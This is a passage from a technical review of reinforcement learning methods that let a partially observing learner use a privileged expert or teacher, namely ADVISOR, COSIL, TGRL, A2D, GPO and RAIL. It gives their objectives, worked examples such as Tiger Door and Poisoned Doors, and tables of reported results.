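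Nguyen, Baisero and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability*, found that copying the expert first and then starting reinforcement learning also did poorly on all of their robotics tasks. Performance dropped suddenly when reinforcement learning began, because the learner often unlearned what it had copied.

Imitation followed by reinforcement learning does much better when the expert's behaviour is nearly right for the learner. In Lava Crossing, an agent that sees only nearby cells has to cross a 25-by-25 grid with ten rivers of lava, and the expert knows the shortest path. The combined method scored 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.88 for the best pure imitation method and 0 for reinforcement learning alone.

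Another simple option is to add the two losses together and train on the sum throughout. Suppose that a learner in Poisoned Doors already knows the code. It opens door 1 with probability $p$ and divides the rest equally among the other doors. If the return and the imitation loss count equally, it maximises

$$\underbrace{p - \tfrac{2}{3}(1-p)}_{\text{return}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log\tfrac{1-p}{3}}_{\text{minus the imitation loss}}.$$

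The best value of $p$ is 0.4, which gives an average return of 0, but always opening door 1 would earn 1. If the learner doesn't know the code, door 1 is worth almost nothing and the best $p$ is 0, so the learner never gets a chance to learn the code. In practice, the sum earned −0.59, no better than pure imitation.

### ADVISOR

Weihs and colleagues propose a method called ADVISOR, short for Adaptive Insubordination, which sets a separate balance for each situation. The learner should copy the expert where it is able to and rely on the reward everywhere else. To find out where it can copy, they add a second output to its network, the *auxiliary head*, which trains only to imitate. The auxiliary head's policy $\pi^{\text{aux}}$ therefore approximates the averaged copy $\bar\pi$. Its distance from the expert determines the weight on imitation:

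$$w(s) = \exp\big(-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi^{\text{aux}}(\cdot \mid h))\big).$$

The main policy, which is the one that acts, then trains on the combined loss

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(s)\,H(\pi^E(\cdot \mid s),\pi(\cdot \mid h)) + (1-w(s))\,L_{\text{RL}}\,\big],$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy from the expert and $L_{\text{RL}}$ is an ordinary reinforcement learning loss. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight falls as the two policies move apart.

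If the expert never acts at random, the weight is the probability that the auxiliary head gives to the expert's action, raised to the power $\alpha$. The following examples use $\alpha = 4$, the smallest value the researchers tried on their small tasks. When the learner chooses a door in Poisoned Doors, the auxiliary head gives the expert's choice a probability of 1/3, so the weight is $(1/3)^4 \approx 0.012$ and nearly all the training comes from the reward. Once the learner has chosen door 1, the correct code is the same in every episode. If the auxiliary head gives the expert's next symbol a probability of 0.99, the weight is about 0.96 and nearly all the training is imitation.

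This probably explains how ADVISOR earned a reward of 1 on Poisoned Doors, the most any learner can. It likely learned from the reward to avoid the unlocked doors and then learned the code from the expert's labels, since it is unlikely to have found the code by trial and error.

The auxiliary head and the main policy train together. At first the auxiliary head can't predict the expert, so the weight is low everywhere and the learner explores. Weihs and colleagues suspect that this early exploration helps even when the expert has no extra information. In the two-dimensional Lighthouse task, when expert and learner saw equally far, all 25 ADVISOR runs came within 5% of the optimum at every sight radius. At a radius of 7, the share of runs that came this close was 72% for behaviour cloning and 8% for DAgger.

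### How well ADVISOR works

The full study covered 15 training methods, four of them versions of ADVISOR, and 13 tasks. On Poisoned Doors and eight grid tasks, Weihs and colleagues trained every method 50 times with randomly drawn settings and reported the expected best result from ten draws, so the competing methods got as much tuning as ADVISOR. The table shows some of the results. A row that covers several methods gives the best score among them on each task.

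| Method | Poisoned Doors | Lava Crossing | Dark Lava Crossing | Dark Wall Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Pure imitation | −0.59 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | −0.17 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.10 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Imitation, then ADVISOR | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.09 |
| ADVISOR with recorded demonstrations | 0 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.06 |

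In the dark tasks, the learner sees nothing until it uses a switch that turns on the lights for the rest of the episode. ADVISOR learned to gather information by using the switch, even though its expert, which already knows the way, never does. In the dark, the expert's moves are hard to predict from the first step, so the reward has the most influence when the switch is useful.

On ordinary Lava Crossing, ADVISOR scored only 0.18 and DAgger 0.14, probably because both methods learn from the learner's own attempts, and a learner that soon walks into lava rarely sees the rest of the route. A version of ADVISOR that used recordings of the expert scored 0.96 on this task but 0 on Poisoned Doors. Weihs and colleagues group the four versions of ADVISOR together in their main comparison. As a group, they match or beat the other groups on every task, but no single version did well on all of them.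 Starting with imitation also ruined ADVISOR's performance on Poisoned Doors, as it did for reinforcement learning.

The researchers then compared four methods on navigation in realistic 3D buildings, using a shortest-path planner as the expert. In PointNav, the learner must reach a given position, and in ObjectNav it must find an object of a given type. The table gives success rates after a tenth of training and at the end.

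| Method | PointNav, 10% | PointNav, end | ObjectNav, 10% | ObjectNav, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 54.7% | 79.0% | 11.1% | 31.6% |
| Imitation | 35.5% | 76.7% | 8.8% | 13.6% |
| Sum of both losses | 56.7% | 78.2% | 11.7% | 19.8% |
| ADVISOR | 67.3% | 88.2% | 22.7% | 29.9% |

On PointNav, ADVISOR had a clear advantage throughout. On ObjectNav, ADVISOR learned much faster at first, but reinforcement learning alone finished slightly ahead. ADVISOR still scored a little higher (14.1 against 13.1) on a measure of efficiency that combines success with path length. An expert that knows the object's location never has to search for it, so its advice may help less as the learner gets better at searching.

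ADVISOR still needs some tuning, too. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 10 for PointNav, 20 for ObjectNav and 0.01 for a task in which several agents with limited sight must coordinate.

### Predictable experts can still be wrong

ADVISOR weights imitation by how well the learner can predict the expert, but an expert can be predictable even where copying it is bad for the learner. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of ADVISOR on Tiger Door and found that it did no better than pure imitation. The expert's route is the same in every episode until the corridor splits towards the two possible goals. Until then, the auxiliary head predicts the expert almost perfectly, so the weight is close to one and the learner trains to walk straight past the turning for the button. The weight falls only at the split, by which point the learner should already have pressed the button.

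The opposite mistake is less harmful. If the expert picks between two equally good routes for reasons that the learner can't see, the weight at that point is only $0.5^4 = 0.06$, even though following the expert would do no harm. The learner then has to learn from the reward what it could have copied.

Another problem is that the weight depends on the hidden state. At a parked van with nobody behind it, the auxiliary head assigns probability 0.95 to the expert's choice to drive on, so with $\alpha = 4$ the weight is 0.81. At an identical van with a pedestrian behind it, the expert brakes, and the weight is about 0.000006. The braking labels therefore contribute almost nothing to the imitation loss, which trains the learner to drive on at every van. The reward, in contrast, counts more than five times as much at a van with a pedestrian as at one without. The combined objective therefore balances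 the risks differently from the actual task.

Weihs and colleagues recognise that situations that look identical to the learner can have different weights, and suggest averaging the divergence over them. Every van would then have a weight of 0.45. In all their experiments, however, they used the simpler measure, without averaging.

### COSIL: agreement as part of the reward

Nguyen and colleagues use a single weight for all situations but make agreement with the expert part of the reward. Their method, COSIL (cross-observability soft imitation learning), maximises

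$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t - \alpha\,D(\pi^E(\cdot \mid s_t),\,\pi(\cdot \mid h_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ measures how far the learner's policy is from the expert's.

In ADVISOR, the imitation loss at each step affects only the learner's choice at that step. A COSIL learner also considers the penalty for disagreeing with the expert later. This can encourage it to gather information, because once it knows what the expert knows, it can agree with the expert for the rest of the episode. But it usually has to disagree with the expert while gathering information, so whether the penalty helps depends on how long that takes and how much disagreement the information prevents later.

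Engineers choose a target $\bar D$ for the average disagreement, and the training adjusts $\alpha$ to meet it:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[D] - \bar D\big),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. If the learner disagrees with the expert more than the target allows, the penalty rises. The right target depends on how much the learner ought to disagree, which engineers don't know in advance, so Nguyen and colleagues searched for a good value on each task. On one task they tried seven values, and training was stable for about half of them.

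COSIL did about as well as ADVISOR on three tasks and considerably better on three others, with four runs of each method. In one task where COSIL did better, a car must reach a flag that may be at either end of a track, and it can find out which end only by visiting a second flag first. The expert goes straight to the correct end.

The researchers also transferred policies from simulation to a real robot arm. Two blocks looked the same to the arm's cameras, but only one was movable. The arm had to find that block by trying to move them, then pick it up. COSIL succeeded in eight out of ten attempts and ADVISOR in six. Nguyen and colleagues expect the difference to shrink with more trials, because both methods succeeded nine times out of ten in simulation.

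In two further experiments, mixing the signals worked less well than using one alone. On a grid task where the learner's best route was close to the expert's, behaviour cloning beat both COSIL and ADVISOR. In the second experiment, a robot finger had to find the larger of two bumps, with a heavy penalty for settling on it without having touched the smaller one. The expert knew which bump was larger and went straight there. Reinforcement learning without the expert did better than COSIL, and ADVISOR failed to learn the task. When an expert is this misleading, another option is to change the expert, as Warrington and colleagues do with A2D.

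### TGRL: checking whether the expert helps

Shenfeld and colleagues judge the expert by its effect on the return. Their method, Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning (TGRL), trains two policies at once. The main policy $\pi$ maximises the reward minus a penalty for disagreeing with the expert, as in COSIL, while a second policy $\pi_R$ maximises the reward alone. The main policy has to satisfy the constraint

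$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_R),$$

so the expert's guidance must not leave it worse off than the reward-only policy. A standard technique for constrained optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier, turns this into an adjustable penalty. The weight on the expert is $\alpha/(1+\lambda)$, and after each round of training

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\ \lambda - \mu\,[J(\pi) - J(\pi_R)]\big\},$$

where $\mu$ is a step size. If the main policy earns less than the reward-only policy, $\lambda$ rises and the expert counts for less. At $\lambda = 0$ the expert has its full weight, and at $\lambda = 3$ it has a quarter of it.

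Each policy collects half of the training episodes, and both learn from all of them, so the reward-only policy can benefit from good behaviour that the expert helped the main policy find. Shenfeld and colleagues found this sharing necessary on difficult tasks. Without it, the reward-only policy can remain so weak that beating it proves little.

TGRL solved all four tasks in the main comparison, including Tiger Door, with the same settings throughout. COSIL did about as well on three of them when using the best of eight targets for each task, but its average performance over the eight targets was much lower.

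They then trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen to a given orientation using only touch and the positions of its joints. The teacher knew the pen's exact position and succeeded 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning without the teacher reached 47%, copying 54% and TGRL 73%. TGRL closed 19 points of the 24-point gap between copying and the teacher, and the rest may be impossible to close for a learner that can't see the pen. The teacher's weight was high early in training and fell as the learner improved. No fixed weight the researchers tried did as well.

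TGRL can also learn from flawed teachers. On Tiger Door, the learner always reached the goal, even with a teacher that reached it only 40% of the time. On a version of Lava Crossing where reinforcement learning alone never succeeded, the learner succeeded 97% of the time with a teacher whose success rate was 80%, and 65% of the time with one whose rate was 40%.

TGRL's comparison of returns sets one weight for every state, but the expert in Poisoned Doors is misleading at the unlocked doors and useful at the lock. Lowering the weight would stop the learner from opening the bad doors, but would also reduce the expert's help with the code. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest varying the weight by state as future work. They also warn that a learner may get stuck close to the expert's behaviour if every small departure lowers the return, even though a large one would raise it.

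### ELF Distillation: using the copy to recognise good positions

In Tiger Door, a copy of the expert never learns to press the button, but it can learn to walk to the goal once the button has been pressed. Its expected return is −54 from the start but at least 4 after the press, because no more than eight moves remain. A second policy could therefore learn to press the button if it received a bonus for reaching situations from which the copy does well.

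In *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them*, Walsman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) developed a method of this kind, ELF Distillation (Explorer Learning from Follower). "Impossibly good" experts have extra information that lets them earn more reward than any learner could. The researchers give criteria that an expert must meet for a learner to find its own best policy from the expert's advice alone, and they designed ELF Distillation for experts that don't meet them. They report that it beat several strong alternatives on grid tasks and in VizDoom, a first-person 3D environment.

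Shenfeld and colleagues built a related method for their own comparison. They first trained a copy and estimated its expected return $V$ from each situation, then trained a new policy on the reward

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

The extra terms cancel over an episode because the value added at one step is subtracted at the next. If $V$ is zero at the end, only $-V(s_0)$ is left, which the learner's actions can't change. The best policy therefore stays the same however poor the copy is, and there is no weight to choose. The copy affects only how soon the learner receives a signal that it is making progress. Even so, this method learned more slowly than the others and did not do well on every task. That is only indirect evidence about ELF Distillation, because Shenfeld and colleagues had adapted the method to a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

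| Method | How the expert influences the learner | What sets the balance | Varies with the situation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVISOR | Imitation loss at each step | How well the learner can predict the expert | Yes |
| COSIL | Penalty for disagreement, now and later | A target for average disagreement | No |
| TGRL | Penalty for disagreement, now and later | Whether the expert's guidance raises the return | No |
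| Reward from the copy's value | Bonus for reaching situations where the copy does well | Nothing to set | Yes, through the bonus |

These comparisons all come from researchers introducing one of the competing methods, and most use small tasks. The controlled study by Song and colleagues in 2025 compared copying with reinforcement learning but did not test ways of combining them. Its result still suggests that a combined method should rely more on the expert when the hidden state changes predictably, and more on the reward when it changes at random.

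### When there is no reward

All of these methods need a reward during training. A learner trained only on recordings of an expert cannot discover that looking would have helped. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* proposes a method for this case, BIG, which first infers the expert's goal and then finds the best way for a less informed learner to achieve it.

One of its examples is a version of the tiger problem with gold behind the safe door. The reward is 10 for opening the door to the gold, −100 for opening the door to the tiger, and −1 for listening, which in the simplest case always reveals where the tiger is. Ignoring discounting, a learner that copies the expert opens a door at random and earns −45 on average, while one that listens first earns 9.

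BIG has three stages. The first is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. BIG assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\omega$, and that the expert is more likely to take an action the more valuable it is:

$$p(a \mid s,\theta,\omega) \propto \exp\big(Q(s,a,\theta,\omega)/\alpha\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the hidden fact, such as the tiger's position, $Q$ is the expert's expected return after the action, and $\alpha$ now controls how often the expert takes worse actions. Bayes' rule then turns the recordings into a probability distribution over $\omega$.

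The inference has to account for the hidden fact. In another example, an expert prefers a route to its goal that carries no penalty, but that route is usually closed, so the expert usually has to take one with a penalty of 1. A method that ignores the closures wrongly infers that the expert prefers the penalized route. BIG avoided this mistake, and a policy trained on its inferred reward did as well as one trained on the true reward.

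But the recordings don't reveal the penalty for listening, because the expert would never listen, whether the penalty was 1 point or 50. In the second stage, engineers therefore supply a *cost-of-exploration prior*. They list the exploratory actions or states and set the reward for each to $k$ times the largest possible reward, where $k$ is a number or a distribution that expresses their uncertainty. In the third stage, BIG uses reinforcement learning in a simulator to find the policy with the highest expected return under the combined reward and the learner's belief about $\theta$. This policy listens if the expected benefit of the information outweighs the penalty.

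In the tiger example, $k$ doesn't have to be very accurate. With the true rewards for the doors and a perfect signal, listening once is better than guessing unless the penalty for listening is more than 55 points. When the signal was unreliable, higher values of $k$ led the learner to listen and choose the right door more often. But at $k = 1$, listening was worth as much as the gold, and the learner never opened a door.

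A larger test used a maze that the learner saw as an image from above. With a suitable $k$, BIG did about as well as a learner trained on a handwritten reward. Without the prior, the learner picked its first door at random. The learner listened too much or too little when $k$ was too high or too low, but a range of values in between worked well.

BIG works without a given reward, but it needs a simulator in which the hidden facts vary as they do in use, suitable features for the reward, and an expert that acts well given what it knows. The goal must also be the same whatever the hidden facts are. In the experiments, the researchers gave BIG the exact formula for updating its belief, which a real system would have to learn.

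Above all, someone has to know in advance which exploratory actions are acceptable. For instance, the fruit-picking robot in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* has no sense of touch, so when it is unsure about a fruit, it should turn the fruit on its branch and look at the other side. Its human teachers never do this, so engineers would have to list turning the fruit as an option and estimate how much to penalize it.

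## Can the expert be changed so that the learner can follow it?

ADVISOR, COSIL and TGRL leave the expert as it is and adjust how much the learner relies on it. If the expert is itself a trained program, engineers can change it instead. Li, Xie and Lu (2025) illustrate the potential benefit with a small example in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*. A prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. It is worth 2 behind the left door and 1 behind the right, and only the expert can see where it is.

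| Expert's policy | Expert's average return | Copy's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door with the prize | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Always open the left door | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary training produces the first expert, because it rewards the expert only for its own success. The second expert gets less reward, but a learner that copies it gets as much as any learner can without seeing the prize. Several methods therefore train the expert so that the learner copying it does well.

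### A2D: scoring the expert by its copy

Warrington and colleagues developed *adaptive asymmetric DAgger*, or A2D, which judges an expert by the return of its averaged copy. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the expert's network and $\bar\pi_\theta$ for the copy, the objective is

$$\max_\theta J(\bar\pi_\theta).$$

A2D starts with an untrained expert and an untrained learner, and repeats three steps:

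1. Collect episodes with a mixture of the two policies. At each step, the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta$, and the learner chooses it otherwise.
2. Adjust the expert by reinforcement learning, in the direction that raises the learner's return.
3. Train the learner to copy the adjusted expert, as in DAgger.

The value of $\beta$ shrinks each round, so the learner soon takes all the actions. Warrington and colleagues multiplied it by 0.8 each round in their grid tasks and set it to zero from the start in their driving task.

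The second step is what distinguishes A2D from DAgger. Once $\beta$ is zero, the expert's parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,h,a)\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi^E_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid h)}\;Q^{\pi}(h,a)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi^E_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

The gradient at the end is the change that would make the expert more likely to take action $a$ in state $s$. The fraction is an importance weight, which corrects for the learner having chosen the action. For example, if the expert would take the action with probability 0.6 and the learner took it with probability 0.2, its weight is 3. $Q^\pi(h,a)$ is the expected return if the learner takes action $a$ and then continues with its own policy.

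This value depends on the learner's history and not on the true state, so an action gets the same credit in all states the learner cannot tell apart. In the two-door game, opening the left door is worth 1 on average and opening the right door is worth 0.5. The expert therefore learns to open the left door even when it can see the prize behind the right one. In Tiger Door, pressing the button gets credit for what the learner can do afterwards, so the expert learns to press it even though it already knows where the goal is.

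The formula leaves out the effect that changing the expert has on how the learner will act later in the episode. Warrington and colleagues show that the best value of this simplified objective is a lower bound on the best value of the full one.

### When A2D is sure to work

Warrington and colleagues prove (Theorem 3) that an idealised version of A2D converges to the best policy available to the learner. In each round, the idealised algorithm finds the best possible expert for the current learner, and the learner then copies it exactly. The theorem also assumes that the learner's network can represent the average of any expert, and that some expert has an average equal to the learner's best policy.

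The last assumption can fail even in simple tasks. In Lighthouse, the learner's best policy is to walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. Suppose it walks right first. For the copy to be certain of stepping right from cell 3 on the way out, the expert must step right from there wherever the goal is. But if the goal is at the left end, the learner must step left from cell 3 on the way back. An expert that sees only its own position and the goal is in the same state both times, so it cannot demonstrate both moves without a record of what the learner has seen.

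$Q^\pi(h,a)$ is also difficult to estimate, because it is an average over all the states the learner might be in, but an episode has only one true state. To avoid training another network, Warrington and colleagues usually estimate it from the rewards that follow in the sampled episode, known as Monte Carlo returns. These rewards depend on the true state, which the expert can see, so the expert can again learn to exploit what it knows. In the two-door game, it would open the right-hand door when the prize was there, collect a reward of 1, and become more likely to do so again.

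Warrington and colleagues observed this failure in a version of Tiger Door with the goal one move away. The expert earned 18 and the learner −42, the average of 18 for the goal and −102 for the hazard. When they trained a separate network to estimate $Q^\pi$, A2D found the right policy. With the goal one or two squares further away, A2D succeeded with or without the extra network.

The extra squares help because they let the return estimate rely partly on a learned value function, which uses the learner's history and so averages over the hidden states, as the theory requires. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between this function and sampled rewards. At $\lambda = 1$ the estimate uses only sampled rewards, and A2D made no progress even with the goal further away. Lower values worked better, although training became unstable at $\lambda = 0$. Warrington and colleagues recommend starting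 without the extra network and adding it if the expert and learner continue to differ in their returns or actions.

### What A2D achieved

On Frozen Lake and Tiger Door, A2D reached the best rewards available to the learner, 4 and 2. The other methods compared each failed on at least one task. Under A2D, the divergence between expert and learner rose at first, while the expert was learning to use the full state, and then fell towards zero as $\beta$ shrank, so A2D had produced an identifiable policy pair. The divergence stayed high when the expert was fixed.

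A2D needed about as many interactions as reinforcement learning with full access to the state. Reinforcement learning from images did not solve the tasks in that many interactions, but it solved them quickly when Warrington and colleagues replaced the images with a short list of numbers containing the same limited information. The main obstacle was therefore perception, which A2D avoids by having an expert with compact inputs do the trial and error. The expert still has to discover the button, so to help it explore, the researchers gave it a bonus for random behaviour ten times as large as in their ordinary reinforcement learning runs.

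In the driving task with the child behind the truck, A2D learned more slowly than plain imitation but earned more reward and avoided collisions. Its expert was a small neural network that took six numbers as input.

### Penalising what the learner cannot copy

Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, let the teacher pursue its own return but subtract a penalty for disagreement with the learner:

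$$\max_{\pi^E}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^E(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h_t))\big)\Big].$$

This is much like COSIL's objective with the roles swapped, since here the teacher adapts to the learner. As part of the reward, the penalty steers the teacher away from situations in which the learner would act differently. Its gradient also pulls the teacher's actions towards the learner's in the situations the teacher does visit.

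Calculating the penalty directly would require simulating a camera image at every step, which is slow. Messikommer and colleagues therefore train a third network, the proxy student, to predict the learner's behaviour from the teacher's inputs. The simulator then produces images for only a sample of situations. All three networks share a final layer that turns internal features into actions, and only the task reward trains this layer.

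The teacher's objective still differs from the learner's return, so the result depends on the weight $\alpha$. In the two-door game, suppose the learner always exactly copies the teacher's average behaviour. The best teacher then ignores its private information only if $\alpha$ is at least 2.08. With $\alpha = 1$, it still opens the right-hand door more often when the prize is there, and the learner earns 0.86, compared with 0.75 from ordinary copying and the 1 it could have earned. Doubling the value of both prizes would also double the necessary weight.

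Messikommer and colleagues first tested the method on a maze in which the learner could not tell lava from safe ground. The teacher gave up its shortcut through the maze and walked around the outside, and the learner reached the goal in every test run.

In a harder test, a drone had to avoid pillars. The teacher received the distance to each pillar, while the learner had a camera with a limited field of view. An ordinary teacher has no reason to point the camera in any particular direction, but the penalised teacher turned the drone to face the direction of flight. Its learner succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 8% for DAgger and 30–35% for three other methods. But a version without the penalty or its gradient reached 38%, so most of the advantage over DAgger came from other parts of the design, such as the shared layer. The remaining eight points are weak evidence that the penalty helped,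 because each figure comes from three training runs and the runs without the penalty had a standard deviation of 11 points.

The evidence is stronger for a robot arm that had to open a drawer without blocking its own camera's view of the handle. The learner succeeded 61% of the time without the penalty or its gradient, and between 77% and 95% of the time with both, depending on the weight. The gradient seems to matter more than the change in reward. Success was 47% when only the gradient was removed, although this varied greatly between runs, and 74% when only the penalty in the reward was removed.

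### Keeping the expert one step ahead

Li and colleagues take a different approach in *Guided Policy Optimization*, or GPO. They call the expert the *guider*, and it never gets far ahead of the learner. Each round has four steps:

1. The guider collects episodes.
2. Reinforcement learning improves the guider, using the full state.
3. The learner copies the guider.
4. The guider goes back to the learner's policy, a step that Li and colleagues call *backtracking*.

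In the two-door game, suppose both policies initially open the left door with probability 0.5. A small reinforcement learning step raises the guider's probability of opening the left door to, say, 0.60 when the prize is there. When the prize is on the right, the step lowers that probability by only half as much, to 0.45, because that prize is worth half as much. The learner copies the average, 0.525, and the guider starts the next round from 0.525 in both cases. Repeating this brings the learner ever closer to always opening the left door.

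An ordinary expert takes many such steps before the learner copies it. By then it opens the correct door every time, so the average of its actions no longer shows which prize was larger. GPO averages after each step, when the sizes of the changes still reflect the rewards.

Li and colleagues prove that, with exact copying and backtracking, the learner's policy changes as if it were learning from the reward directly:

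$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\big\{-\eta\,\langle \nabla J(\pi_k),\,\pi\rangle + D(\pi,\pi_k)\big\}.$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of policies available to the learner and $\eta$ is the step size. The first term favours changes that raise the return, and the second keeps the new policy close to the old one. GPO can therefore learn to gather information. In a version of the tiger problem where the learner has to listen before choosing a door, every GPO variant found the best policy, including one whose learner trained only by copying.

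In practice, Li and colleagues let the guider stay slightly ahead of the learner, because it then collects better episodes. GPO-penalty penalizes the guider for diverging from the learner, and adjusts the penalty to keep the divergence near a chosen threshold. GPO-clip acts only when the guider's probability for an action differs too much from the learner's, in which case it stops the guider from moving further away and pulls it back. The learner can also train on the reward, using the guider's episodes.

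Li and colleagues tested GPO on 28 simulated control tasks in which the learner received noisy readings without joint velocities. GPO-clip generally did best, followed by GPO-penalty and then reinforcement learning with a privileged critic. Methods with a separately trained teacher did well only on versions of two of the seven underlying tasks, and their performance fell quickly as noise increased. GPO ran 10–20% slower than reinforcement learning with a privileged critic.

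Copying explains only part of these results. The version of GPO whose learner only copied usually did worse than reinforcement learning with a privileged critic. On a simulated humanoid, a learner that used the guider's episodes but never copied its actions did better than that baseline, so part of the gain came from good data. Copying mattered more in 15 memory tasks, such as recalling cards. GPO-clip generally did best on these tasks, even though its learner did not train on the reward in most of them.

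The guider can still adopt a policy that the learner cannot follow. In a hard counting task, both versions of GPO did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues attribute this to a threshold that let the guider use facts the learner's network had not retained. They argue that A2D is more exposed to this problem because it has no explicit backtracking step and the distance between its two policies can grow over many rounds.

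### Taking private information out of the teacher's inputs

A teacher cannot act on information that its policy never receives. Engineers could delete the private inputs by hand, but they often can't tell which parts of a simulator's state a camera image also reveals. In *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) train a network to separate the private part of each observation from the common part, which both teacher and learner can recover. They later developed the method into RAIL (Representation-Aligned Imitation Learning).

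RAIL has two encoders, networks that turn the teacher's state and the learner's observation into lists of numbers, $z^T$ and $z^S$. A single policy acts on these lists. It trains on the teacher's, and the learner later uses the same policy with its own. The encoders train on pairs of observations from the same moment, using a contrastive loss:

$$-\log \frac{\exp(z_i^T \cdot z_i^S/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_i^T \cdot z_j^S/\tau)}.$$

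The loss is small when the teacher's list for moment $i$ matches the learner's list for that moment better than it matches the learner's lists for other moments. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from poor ones. RAIL also uses the same loss with the teacher and learner swapped. Private information doesn't help find the right match, so the loss doesn't reward the encoder for keeping it. In theory, this recovers exactly the common part if the two private parts are independent of each other once the common part is known.

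Two further losses make paired lists nearly identical and keep changes in the encoders from disrupting the policy. The reward must not train the encoders, because private information helps the teacher earn reward and the encoder would learn to include it in the list. Mammadov and colleagues tested this in Corners, a grid task in which the goal is in one of four corners and only the teacher knows which. When the reward could change the encoders, the teacher always succeeded but the learner succeeded only 28% of the time. When it could not, both always succeeded. A separate network predicted the goal's location from the teacher's list correctly 25.4% of the time, about as often as chance. It predicted the agent's own position, which both teacher and learner could observe, perfectly.

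They compared RAIL with other methods on Corners and three more tasks. In TunnelVision, a grid of obstacles, the learner has to turn to see cells that the teacher always sees. In CollectHealth, an agent gathers five boxes in a room, and the learner uses a camera instead of the list of box positions that the teacher gets. In QuarterCheetah, a robot runs, and the learner sees only the right half of each image. The first three rows give the learner's success rate, and the last gives its return.

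| Task | DAgger | Student-Informed Teacher Training | RAIL | Reinforcement learning without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 0.38 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TunnelVision | 0.15 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CollectHealth | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| QuarterCheetah | −484 | 721 | 2,510 | 1,824 |

When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the same information as their teachers, DAgger and the other imitation methods came close to the teachers on every task, so missing information was the main reason these methods had failed. COSIL also did badly in this comparison and in the one by Messikommer and colleagues, but both used a fixed disagreement target of 0.5, so neither shows how well COSIL does with proper tuning.

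RAIL's teacher no longer has more information than the learner, so it must search for the goal or the boxes just as the learner would. Its only remaining advantage is that its inputs are compact. On Corners and TunnelVision, where the learner's inputs were also compact, reinforcement learning without a teacher did equally well. On QuarterCheetah, RAIL earned more reward than reinforcement learning from images and took about four hours, compared with seven. Mammadov and colleagues offer no guarantee that the learner can reproduce everything the teacher does.

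### Training the expert with unsteady motors

Song and colleagues tried a simpler change that doesn't involve the learner. They trained experts for a simulated humanoid and dog with various amounts of random noise in the motor commands, then used DAgger to copy each expert in an environment with a noise level of 0.2. Some experts trained with more noise than this had actions that were easier to predict, and their copies earned more reward than copies of the expert trained at 0.2. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

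Song and colleagues attribute this to smoothness, meaning that an expert acts similarly in similar states. A learner is most likely to confuse similar states, and if the expert does almost the same thing in all of them, averaging its actions does little harm. For instance, an expert with perfect control might run along the edge of a ditch and steer according to its exact position. An expert with unsteady motors would keep well away from the edge, so small differences in its position would matter less.

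Engineers could also add noise to the actions of an expert that has already been trained, but its earlier actions would then prepare for precise movements that it no longer makes. An expert that trains with the noise can plan for it. The benefit disappeared when the environment itself had no noise, and Song and colleagues regard the experiment as a proof of concept. They describe the method as a lightweight alternative to A2D, which refines the expert repeatedly. But it cannot replace A2D in Tiger Door, because an expert trained with noisy actions still has no reason to press the button.

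### What changing the expert costs

All these methods can make the expert worse at its own task. This doesn't matter in itself, since engineers discard the expert after training. In the two-door game, the expert has to give up a third of its return for the learner to do well. The loss becomes a problem when it is larger than the learner's limits require. On QuarterCheetah, the teacher from Student-Informed Teacher Training earned 963, compared with 2,187 for an ordinary teacher. Reinforcement learning from the learner's half-images earned 1,824, so the penalty had reduced the teacher's return more than necessary.

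An adapted expert is also specific to its learner. An ordinary expert can label data for robots with any set of sensors, but one that A2D or GPO has fitted to one camera may need retraining for another. A2D can start from an existing expert, but Warrington and colleagues warn that training may then get stuck at a poor policy. RAIL makes it easier to change the task, though not the sensors. Mammadov and colleagues kept the trained encoders and taught the teacher a new task without producing new images. In a version of CollectHealth with different objects to collect, the learner then succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 84% after full retraining.

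Warrington and colleagues recommend trying plain imitation first if an expert is already available, although it may fail seriously. If there is no reliable expert and the learner's observations are simple, they recommend direct reinforcement learning. They suggest A2D when the learner's observations are complex and a simulator can also supply a compact state.

None of these methods can adjust a human demonstrator or a fixed program such as a shortest-path planner, because neither has trainable parameters. Engineers could rewrite a planner by hand, for example to make it slow down at every parked truck, but they would first have to know what the learner should do.

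## Is privileged information safer in a critic than in an expert?

A learner that receives a reward doesn't have to copy an expert. Engineers can give the privileged information to the critic, which judges actions during training, and let the learner choose the actions itself.

### Actor and critic

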